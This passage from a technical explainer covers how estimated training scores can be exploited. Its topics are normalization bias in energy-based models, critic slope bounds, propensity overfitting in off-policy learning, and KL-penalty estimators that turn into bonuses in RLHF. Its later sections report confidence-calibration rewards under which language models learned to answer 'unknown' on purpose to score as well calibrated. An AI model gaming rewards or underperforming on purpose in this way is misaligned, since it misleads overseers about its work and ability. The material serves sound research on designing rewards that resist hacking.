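On small photographs, Guth and colleagues report a loss of 3.36 bits per dimension, within the range of 2.99 to 3.81 for the other models they list. They warn that their model may not be exactly normalized, because training does not control the energy far from the data. An undiscovered low-energy region there would raise Z without affecting the reported score. For an image with 4,096 values, a gain of 0.01 bits per value could come entirely from Z being 2^41, or about two trillion, instead of 1.

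### Why a hard-to-estimate Z improves the score

Evaluating a trained model on new data requires an estimate of Z. Importance sampling draws points from a known density n and averages exp(−E(x))/n(x). This estimate is unbiased, so its expected value is Z. But the score uses log Z, and because the logarithm is concave, the log of the estimate is on average at most log Z.

Suppose Z is 1, and half of it lies in a small region that only one run in a hundred reaches. The other 99 runs estimate Z as 0.5, and the one that reaches the region estimates it as 50.5. These estimates average to 1, but their logarithms average −0.65. Since the log-likelihood is −E(x) − log Z, the evaluation overstates it by 0.65 nats on average, and by 0.69 nats in 99 runs out of 100.

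Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014) note in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* that the probability of overestimating log Z by more than b nats is below e^(−b), which is less than 1% for five nats. No similar limit applies to underestimates.

In the likelihood hacking experiments, the reward was the logarithm of the estimate, so the same bias lowered the reward on average. In an energy-based model, the bias raises the score because the estimated quantity is in the denominator.

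Burda and colleagues show how large the error can be. They used annealed importance sampling, which starts from a simple distribution and changes it into the model's through many intermediate ones. For one restricted Boltzmann machine with 500 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, they tried two starting distributions, each with 100,000 intermediate steps:

| Starting distribution | Usual estimate | Reverse estimate | Gap |
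|---|---|---|---|
| All pixel patterns equally likely | −106.52 | −150.78 | 44.26 |
| Each pixel on as often as in the training data | −124.09 | −124.77 | 0.68 |

The usual estimate of the same model's log-likelihood differs by 17.57 nats between the two rows, while competing models often differ by about one nat. Adding intermediate steps doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because the wrong estimate can level off as if it had converged.

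The paper's remedy, the reverse estimate, starts from a test image and runs the annealing backwards. This gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the forward process would have produced that image. Because this estimate isn't in a denominator, its logarithm tends to be too low. When the two estimates agree, both are probably close to the truth. The check can fail, though, because the annealing process can fit the data better than the model does. For one deeper model, the reverse estimate was at least six nats too high. The reverse annealing also has to run separately for every test image, whereas the usual method estimates Z once.

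Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* that starting from a uniform distribution can give inaccurate estimates for complicated energies, and they calculate a better starting distribution from the network's weights.

If people choose between models by estimated likelihood, they will tend to favor models whose Z the estimator underestimates. Training against such an estimate could make this worse, since lowering the energy in regions the estimator rarely samples would not reduce the estimated likelihood. These are inferences from the mathematics, as the experiments above measured errors on finished models and did not train any model to exploit them.

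Ranking estimation, a noise-contrastive variant, limits the possible gain. Olmin and colleagues show that it amounts to adding the data point itself to the J random points used to estimate Z, so lowering the energy at the data point also raises the estimate of Z. Because the estimate is an average of J + 1 nonnegative terms, it is at least the data point's term divided by J + 1. The estimated log-likelihood can therefore exceed log n(x) by at most log(J + 1), or 2.4 nats with ten random points.

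### Critics whose slope must stay bounded

A second kind of score depends on a bound on slope rather than on total mass. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates samples and another, the critic, gives each sample x a number f(x). In the Wasserstein version, which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced in 2017, the critic's score is its average output on real data minus its average output on generated data.

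The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. It provably equals the highest score that can be reached by a critic whose slope never exceeds one in absolute value. Suppose all real data lie at 0 and all generated data at 3, so the distance is 3. The critic f(x) = −x meets the slope limit and scores 3. The critic f(x) = −100x breaks the limit and scores 300, although the data are the same. Multiplying the critic by a constant multiplies the score, just as adding to c raises the log score.

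The critic's score has the same form as the energy difference in likelihood training. Nijkamp and colleagues note that if updates keep widening this difference, the energies diverge in both directions, and that Wasserstein critics need the slope bound to prevent this. In likelihood training, a steeper energy usually moves the samples to low energy faster, which narrows the difference again.

Researchers have tried three main ways to bound the slope.

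Weight clipping, the original method, clips every weight to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update. This limits how much the network can stretch its input, but the limit depends on the architecture. A 512 by 512 layer with all weights equal to 0.01 can stretch its input by a factor of 5.12, and five such layers can stretch it by about 3,500. Five 64 by 64 layers with the same weights shrink it to about a tenth. The score is therefore not on the same scale as the distance. Clipping also restricts which functions the critic can represent.

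Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the gradient penalty in 2017. It measures the critic's slope at random points on lines between real and generated samples, and subtracts ten times the squared difference between that slope and one. This puts the score on only roughly the right scale, because a slope above one can add more to the score than the penalty subtracts. In the example above, the penalized score of a critic f(x) = −kx is 3k − 10(k − 1)², which is highest at k = 1.15, so the reported distance is 3.45 instead of 3. If the true distance were 20, the best slope would be 2 and the reported distance would be 40. The penalty also checks the slope only at the sampled points.

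Spectral normalization (Miyato et al., 2018) divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch any input. If the functions between the layers have slope at most one, so does the whole network, at every point. This enforces the limit by construction, but it can be too strict. If one layer shrinks a direction that the next preserves, and preserves another that the next shrinks, the network's actual slope may be far below one, and the score then understates the distance. The stretching factor is also estimated iteratively. The estimate is never too high but can be too low, which leaves the slope slightly above the limit until the estimate converges.

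| Method | What it guarantees | Typical error in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | A slope bound of unknown size | Wrong scale, in either direction |
| Gradient penalty | Nothing strict | Too high when the penalty is weak relative to the distance |
| Spectral normalization | Slope at most one, if the stretching factors are exact | Too low |

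## Importance weights and divergence penalties in policy training

An energy-based model learns the wrong energy when its training samples don't follow its own distribution. Two common calculations in policy training also depend on where samples come from. Importance weighting, which estimates a new policy's reward from records of an old policy, fails when training fits the new policy to those records. A KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself, fails when the program samples text from one distribution but computes the penalty with probabilities from another.

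### A policy that memorizes its records

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one headline, chosen at random by an old policy π₀. It records the visitor, the headline, the probability of choosing that headline, and a reward of 1 for a click. To estimate what a new policy π would earn, importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by

w = π(headline) / π₀(headline)

and averages the results. A headline that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. If π is fixed in advance, and π₀ sometimes chooses every headline that π might choose, the estimate is unbiased. The weights also average to 1 in expectation, because Σ π₀ · (π/π₀) = Σ π = 1.

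This calculation assumes that π doesn't depend on which headlines the records happen to contain. Training violates this assumption because it searches for the policy with the highest estimate on those same records.

Suppose the old policy chooses uniformly among k headlines and every headline gets a reward of one click. Every policy then averages one click per visitor. If no visitor appears twice, a policy can memorize the records and show each visitor the recorded headline with probability 1. Each importance weight is then 1/(1/k) = k, so the policy appears to average k clicks per visitor, or 1,000 if there are 1,000 headlines. The policy's probabilities sum to 1 and every weight is correct, so checking the output alone would not reveal the error.

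Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this failure propensity overfitting. The propensity is the old policy's probability of the recorded action. Ordinary overfitting is milder because a model that memorizes its training data can appear to earn, at most, the best possible reward every time.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards changes which policy gets the highest estimate. If every headline earns −1 instead of 1, memorizing gives an estimate of −k. A policy that avoids every recorded headline gets weights of zero and an estimate of 0, which is above the true value of −1. Capping the weights at some number M, a common way to reduce random error, limits the problem but doesn't remove it. With rewards of 1, the memorizing policy still appears to earn M.

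### Dividing by the weights

Swaminathan and Joachims propose the self-normalized estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights:

estimate = Σ w·r / Σ w

In the headline example, the factor k cancels and the estimate is 1. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded rewards, so it always stays within their range, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. For a fixed policy, the estimate has a small bias that disappears as records accumulate.

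They tested it on learning, using four data sets in which a policy assigns several labels to each example. They trained the old policy on 5% of the data, and the learner's only feedback was the number of labels the old policy got wrong. The table shows results for the TMC data set, which has 22 possible labels. It compares POEM, an earlier method with ordinary importance weights, with Norm-POEM, which uses the self-normalized estimator.

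| Method | Training losses | Average weight | Wrong labels per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| POEM | Shifted to be negative | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| POEM | Shifted to be positive | 0.00 | 17.31 |
| Norm-POEM | Shifted to be negative | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| Norm-POEM | Shifted to be positive | 0.94 | 2.08 |

With positive losses, POEM learned to avoid the recorded labels and did worse than random guessing, which would get 11 labels wrong. Norm-POEM beat POEM on all four data sets, even with the shift that suited POEM.

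Self-normalization bounds the error but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each visitor clicks, so every policy's true value is 0.5. A policy can repeat the recorded headlines that earned a click and avoid the others. Its self-normalized estimate is then 1, compared with about k/2 under ordinary weighting. Norm-POEM therefore keeps a penalty on the estimate's variance. Swaminathan and Joachims measured 3.61 wrong labels per example on TMC without that penalty, slightly worse than the old policy's 3.44.

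The estimator also requires that the old policy had some chance of making each choice the new one might make. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that training can otherwise raise the estimate by moving the policy away from the recorded data, which shrinks the sum of the weights. For example, suppose a shop has tried discounts of up to 10%, and a new policy mostly offers about 15%. Only the records near 10% get much weight, so the estimate is roughly the reward for a 10% discount, regardless of what a 15% discount would earn.

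The average weight is a useful warning sign because its expected value is 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many records contribute to the estimate, and rejecting the estimate if this is below 1% of the total. This catches estimates that rest on a few huge weights. But the policy that memorizes every headline passes the check because it gives all n records the same weight k, which makes its effective sample size n, the maximum. Its average weight reveals the problem because it is k instead of 1.

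### Subtracting a baseline instead

Another correction subtracts a constant b from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

estimate = b + average of w·(r − b)

For a fixed policy, the weights have an expected value of 1, so b cancels and the estimate is unbiased. A good choice of b reduces the random error. Suppose the old policy chooses between two headlines with equal probability, the new one chooses headline A 90% of the time, and only A earns a click. The weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for the other headline. With 100 records, the ordinary estimate has a standard error of 0.09 and the self-normalized one about 0.018. With b = 1.125, every record gives the correct value of 0.9.

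*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that, with enough records, the best constant baseline has a mean squared error no higher than that of self-normalization. The proof shows that self-normalization behaves like a baseline equal to the new policy's true value (0.9 in the example), which is usually not the best choice. The result concerns evaluation and assumes bounded weights with an expected value of 1, so it doesn't cover a policy trained on the same records.

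*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) derives the constant baseline that minimizes random error in the training gradient, and a different one for evaluation. In simulated recommendation tasks, the method learned better policies than BanditNet, a version of self-normalization for training on small batches. When each step used all the data, it reached about the same quality as self-normalization, but sooner. The baseline also did better in the paper's evaluation tests, though on real records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN the average errors were 10.8% and 11.1%, too close to separate given the variation between runs.

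Lowering random error does not necessarily protect against memorizing. If every headline earns 1 and b is fixed at 0.9, a policy that memorizes 1,000 headlines appears to earn 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.9. Gupta and colleagues recalculate b from the data, which gives b = 1 here and removes the error, but their theorems concern variance and do not bound the estimate as self-normalization does.

### A penalty that turns into a bonus

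In reinforcement learning for language models, training can push a model towards text that scores well but reads as nonsense. The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 use the KL divergence from the policy π to the reference π_ref:

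total reward = r − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so programs sample a text from the policy and add up log π − log π_ref over its tokens. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, which can't be negative, although the log ratio for a single sample can be. If the policy gives two tokens 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the log ratio is −0.18 or 0.22, with an average of 0.02. Replacing negative values with zero would bias the estimate by raising the average to 0.11.

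If the tokens come from some other distribution μ, the average log ratio becomes

KL(μ, π_ref) − KL(μ, π)

which is negative whenever the samples are closer to the reference than to the policy.

A minimum length can cause this. Many text generators enforce a user-set minimum by blocking the end-of-text token until the text is long enough. Suppose the reference gives that token a probability of 0.1 at some position and the policy gives it 0.99. While the token is blocked, the generator can only choose among the others, which have a total probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference. If the policy keeps the reference's relative odds among them, every token the generator can produce has a log ratio of log(0.01/0.9) = −4.5.

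| Policy's probability for the blocked token | Sampled log ratio | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −4.50 | 2.22 |
| 0.9999 | −9.10 | 2.30 |

The reward subtracts a negative number, so the policy receives a bonus for moving away from the reference. With β = 0.05, the bonus over 20 blocked positions is 4.5, while a correct answer might earn 1. The text doesn't change, because the generator discards the token that carries the extra probability.

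By 2024, Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* described this problem to users of TRL, the company's reinforcement learning library, and warned that exploiting such a bug can be much easier for a model than learning the real reward. One version of the text wrongly has the model giving the end token a very low probability and all other tokens very high ones, which produces a small penalty, as the first row of the table shows. A user in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* quotes a version with the probabilities reversed, which agrees with the calculation.

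The FAQ also describes top-k sampling, which chooses only among the k most likely tokens. Suppose the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.45 each, while the policy gives them 0.05 each and spreads the rest over many others, each below 0.05. With k = 2, the generator picks only those two tokens, and each has a log ratio of −2.2. The version quoted in the forum also mentions padding, the filler tokens that programs add to shorter texts in a batch. If the program counts these tokens, the policy can earn a bonus by giving them low probability. Hugging Face recommended turning off minimum lengths and all filters like top-k during training.

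In another thread, *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports a failed run in which the estimated divergence reached −5,529.82. The library's warning named generation settings as a possible cause, but nobody in the thread established the actual cause.

### Whether training finds the bonus

A high-reward policy is dangerous only if training can reach it, which depends on how the program uses the penalty. The program can include the penalty in the reward, treating the log ratio as a fixed number and making tokens more or less likely according to the total. It can instead include the penalty in the loss, which training reduces by following its derivatives.

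In the blocked-token example, a penalty in the reward partly corrects itself, because the bonus makes the sampled tokens more likely, which takes probability away from the end token and shrinks the bonus. However, most programs first subtract an average reward, so training on a below-average text makes its tokens less likely and can move some of their probability to the end token. The bonus can therefore grow even though it does not itself push the policy in that direction.

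A penalty in the loss pushes the policy directly toward the bonus, because reducing the log ratio means reducing the policy's probability for each sampled token. The generator never samples the end token, so that token gains probability at every step.

Even with correct sampling, the plain log ratio does nothing useful in the loss. Its average derivative is Σ π · ∂log π = Σ ∂π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared this estimator, known as K1, with a popular alternative:

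K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π for the sampled token

K3 is never negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1. Under correct sampling, ρ averages to 1 for the same reason an importance weight does, so K3 has the same average as K1. For the policy that gives the blocked token a probability of 0.99, ρ is 90 and K3 is 84.5, so the bonus becomes a large penalty. The estimate is still far from the true divergence of 2.22, but K3 is smallest when the policy matches the reference.

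Shah and colleagues trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with each estimator in each position:

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | That of the reversed divergence, token by token | Stable |

K1 in the reward also produced better final models than K3 in the loss, the other stable choice. For one model at a low penalty strength, it scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. But K1 is the estimator that can turn from a penalty into a bonus, so the recommendation to use it holds only if the generator samples from the full distribution.

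A third estimator, K2, is half the squared log ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 gives the right gradient but the wrong value when used in the loss, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K2's gradient with K3's value.

Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary avoids the problem at each position. The result doesn't depend on which token the generator picked, and it can't be negative. In the example, it is 2.22 with or without the block. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses this method and reports negligible extra computation, since the models already produce all these probabilities. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) found that it also made training more reliable by reducing random error. The positions still come from sampled text, so the average over whole texts can be inaccurate.

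### Two programs with the same weights

Samples can be wrong even when the settings are correct. Large training systems use a fast inference engine to generate text and a separate program, the trainer, to compute gradients. The two do arithmetic and rounding differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases in which even the most likely token differs between them.

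Importance weights can correct for this mismatch by multiplying each sampled token's gradient by p/q, where p is the probability the trainer gives the token and q is the probability the engine gave it. The correction can do more harm than the error. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through, and p and q then sometimes differ enormously. For one such model, exact weights raised the bound on random error to more than twenty times its value without weights.

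Most programs therefore cap the weights, which introduces some bias. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability under the trainer, so the cap is tighter for likelier tokens. With λ = 1, a token with probability 0.99 has a cap of 1.01 and one with probability 0.1 has a cap of 1.9. Of the corrections they compared on three mixture-of-experts models, this one had the best average over five mathematics tests.

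Outdated weights cause a second mismatch. To save time, many systems let the engine generate text with an old copy of the policy while the trainer updates the current one. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two causes by training a small model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using one engine with low-precision numbers and another that kept the initial weights throughout. With matched sampling, the model solved 46.5% of test puzzles, up from 8.2% before training.

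| Correction | Low-precision engine | Outdated engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Centering subtracts the engine's average of ∂log π at each position. This average is zero when the engine samples from the policy's own distribution, so a constant reward has no effect on the policy. When the two distributions differ, the average is not zero, and a constant positive reward pulls the policy towards the engine's distribution while a constant negative reward pushes it away. The probability of the blocked end token changes for the same reason.

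The low-precision error stayed about the same size during training, but the error from outdated weights grew. Each biased update moved the policy further from the old copy, which made the next update more biased. Importance weights slowed this only for a while. With a larger model, they stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current weights to the engine when it drops that low. This prevented collapses that a KL divergence measured on the engine's own text had failed to detect.

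*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that even the mismatch between the two programs is an optimization problem that grows during training, and reports that lowering the learning rate at the right time suppresses it. Li and colleagues' 40-step runs may be too short to show this growth.

KL penalties also lose their guarantee when the engine's copy of the policy is out of date. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four combinations of estimator (K1 or K3) and placement (in the reward or in the loss) then has an unbiased gradient. In their experiments, though, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized training that failed without a penalty.

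Recording the probabilities the engine sampled from, after all filters and temperature settings, removes a source of error that more samples can't eliminate. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the error from scoring filtered text with unfiltered probabilities into two parts, and only the part due to limited sample size shrinks with more samples.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) bases its whole method on these records. It uses the engine's distribution as the reference for the penalty and fits the log ratio between trainer and engine by regression, so no importance weight can explode. The derivation assumes that trainer and engine give positive probability to the same tokens, which is false if the engine blocks the end token and the trainer doesn't. It also assumes that nobody discards responses because of their outcome, since the remaining responses would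 not be a fair sample of the engine's output.

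## Confidence reports on answers the model chooses itself

People who use a language model need to know how far to trust its answers, so developers often ask the model to state a confidence with each one, such as 70%. The usual training reward gives the model no reason to state it accurately, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whatever the stated confidence. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average reward than admitting ignorance. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on reading questions. It answered 63% of them correctly, but its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

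The apparent fix is to score the confidence with a proper rule such as Brier's quadratic penalty, (c − a)², where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proof that this rule is proper assumes that the event is fixed and the forecaster chooses only the report. That assumption fails here because the event is "my answer is right" and the model also chooses the answer.

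A model that has probability p of being right and honestly reports p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 70%. A model that answers "unknown" to every question and reports 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. Any model can do this, whereas reaching zero by being certain of success requires knowing the answers.

Some training methods stay close to the fixed-event setting. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write its answer first, then reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. The loss is Σ qᵢ(a − i/100)², where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that for a fixed question and a fixed chance of success, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest that chance. Training differentiates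 the loss only through these confidence probabilities, after the answer is written, so it does not directly reward a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a high reward makes the whole response more likely, including the answer.

### Paying for correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues add the two rewards. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays

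a − (c − a)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². Averaging over the chance p of being right gives 2pc − c², which equals

p² − (c − p)²

Both parts of their theorem follow from this. For any answer, the best confidence to state is c = p. The expected reward is then p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. If a model has three candidate answers with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The reward for a deliberate error with confidence 0 is zero.

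The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They calculated the expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

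| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other data sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all the calibration error there. On unfamiliar data sets it did better than the alternatives, but its calibration error was still large, at 0.21. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped significantly.

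### When giving up pays

The result depends on the balance between the two rewards. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCR's reward, there called Brier-1, with two variants. Brier-2 doubles the quadratic penalty. Log-1 replaces that penalty with the log score, so a right answer earns 1 + log c and a wrong one earns log(1 − c).

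All three rewards are proper for any fixed answer, so a model with probability p of being correct maximizes its expected reward by reporting p. The maximum is p² under Brier-1, 2p² − p under Brier-2, and p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) under Log-1.

| Chance of being right | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
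| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence gets a reward of about 0 under every rule. It therefore has a higher expected reward than a real attempt when the chance of success is below 50% under Brier-2, or below about 64.8% under Log-1.

A model can lower its chance of success, p, all the way to zero by sometimes or always answering with nonsense, but it can't raise p above what its knowledge allows. Each of the three rewards is a convex function of p, so it is highest at one end of this range, and the best strategy is either to try as hard as possible or to give up completely. The effect of a small change in p doesn't always show which is better. For example, Brier-2 is lowest at 25%, so a model with a 30% chance earns slightly more by getting slightly better, but much more by giving up.

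### One condition to check

Tan and colleagues use the term confidence reward hacking for answering wrongly on purpose to improve calibration. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and call it non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

1. Interpretability: f(c) rises with c, and g(c) falls.
2. Propriety: for every chance p, the expected reward p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
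3. Best effort: the expected reward for an honest report, p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), rises with p.

A weaker version allows ties. Plain correctness training meets it because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever confidence the model states.

Their theorem covers rewards with continuous derivatives. It states that a reward meets the weak conditions exactly when some function h, never positive, satisfies

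f′(c) = (c − 1)·h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c)

and f is at least as large as g as the confidence approaches zero. If h is negative everywhere, the reward meets the strict conditions too.

The equations for the slopes come from propriety. If the expected reward is highest at c = p, its slope there is zero, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0. This fixes the ratio of f′ to g′, and h is the factor they share. The expected reward then has slope (c − p)·h(c) at any confidence c. When h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p, then falls. A negative h also determines the signs of f′ and g′, which gives interpretability.

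For best effort, let p vary while the report stays honest. The derivative of p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p) is

f(p) − g(p) + [p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p)]

and the bracket is zero. Trying harder therefore pays exactly when a right answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the difference between them is smallest at zero confidence, and that is the only place anyone needs to check.

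If the Brier penalty has weight k, then at confidence 0 a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes for any k up to 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that passes. The log score fails at every weight because log c falls without limit as the confidence c approaches zero, and no fixed bonus for correctness can offset that. Damani and colleagues had already shown that the log score can't replace Brier's and that bounded proper scores can, given a large enough bonus.

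These rewards can also be read as bets. Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so a mistake loses 3 points at t = 0.75. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Given many such quizzes with different thresholds, a stated confidence c can be treated as a choice to answer in every quiz whose threshold is below c. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted sum of such quizzes, plus a fixed amount for each answer that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. RLCR gives threshold t the weight 2(1 − t).

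Under this reading, a model that deliberately answers wrong and reports confidence 0 enters no quizzes, so it wins nothing. A model that reports its confidence honestly enters only the quizzes with a positive expected payoff, so it can never do worse on average.

### Models that learned to answer "unknown"

Damani and colleagues had also tried hackable rewards but, according to Tan and colleagues, found no concrete evidence of hacking when they trained for correctness and calibration together. Tan and colleagues, who trained three small open models, did find evidence of hacking. They ran the widest set of tests on the smallest version of Qwen 2.5 they used, which has 3 billion parameters. The table shows this model's accuracy on a HotpotQA variant in which easy questions come with both relevant texts, medium ones with one and hard ones with neither.

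| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Calibration error, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 |

Choosing models by calibration error alone would favor the ones that answer nothing correctly. A common second check, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't expose this problem. Log-1 scores 0.97 and Brier-1 scores 0.75, where 0.5 is chance level, because "unknown" with confidence 0 is very easy to recognize as wrong.

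The losses under Brier-2 match the theory. The model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than it did with correctness-only training, and 54% fewer on hard ones, where its chance of being right was more often below the threshold. Tan and colleagues picked three questions by hand to illustrate the pattern. In the last training step, the model attempted the first question all eight times, with confidences of 60 or 70. It attempted the second twice and gave up six times, and it gave up every time on the third.

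A developer could easily miss this kind of failure, because overall accuracy may still rise if training improves the answers to easy questions while the model gives up on hard ones.

### Where training departed from the theory

Models do not always exploit a hackable reward. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the same Qwen model scored 67.1% with Brier-2 and 67.4% with correctness-only training. On DeepMath, a harder collection, Brier-2 and Log-1 both reduced its accuracy from 42.4% to almost zero. This may be partly because the model had a well over 50% chance of answering most BigMath questions correctly. But it also kept trying to answer the hardest third of BigMath questions, where it was right only about 32% of the time.

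Gemma 4, a small Google model, behaved differently again. With Log-1 it answered 18.1% of the hard HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 16.9% after correctness-only training. With Brier-2, which should be harder to hack than Log-1, it answered 6.7% correctly. The theory identifies the best strategy, but a model may not find it because it learns only from responses it produces. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the exploit.

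The non-hackable rewards mostly worked as intended. Tan and colleagues tested seven that depend on confidence. With the small Qwen model on the HotpotQA variant, all seven kept accuracy within 2.5 percentage points of correctness-only training at every difficulty. The rewards differ in which confidence errors they penalize most. For a stated confidence c, the Brier-log hybrid gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 50%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.40 and stating 10% lowers it by only 0.11, while RLCR lowers it by 0.16 in either case. On BigMath, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points after correctness-only training, 2 points after RLCR, and less than 1 point after training with the hybrid.

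The hybrid meets all three conditions, but on DeepMath it reached an accuracy of only 26.4%, against 42.4% for correctness-only training. Best effort guarantees that a better answer earns more, but not how much more. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the correctness reward, 0.03 to RLCR's and only 0.016 to the hybrid's. Such small incentives matter most on a hard data set. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model's initial overconfidence also contributes, because it lets responses with low confidence earn more at first. Those responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

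Weak incentives may also explain why some models kept declining to answer. Before training, Gemma declined 42% of the hard HotpotQA questions. Training with one non-hackable reward reduced this only to 39%, while correctness-only training reduced it to 0.3%.

Some comparisons are weak evidence either way. On DeepMath, a larger Qwen model scored 79% with Log-1 and 45% with correctness-only training, but more than half of its responses in the second case were in an invalid format. In several early runs with the small Qwen model, the stated confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 even as accuracy improved. The model's written analyses often expressed high confidence in the answer, so it was probably using a scale of 0 to 10. Tan and colleagues repeated these runs and reported the repeats, in which the problem mostly did not recur.

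### Limiting the range of confidence

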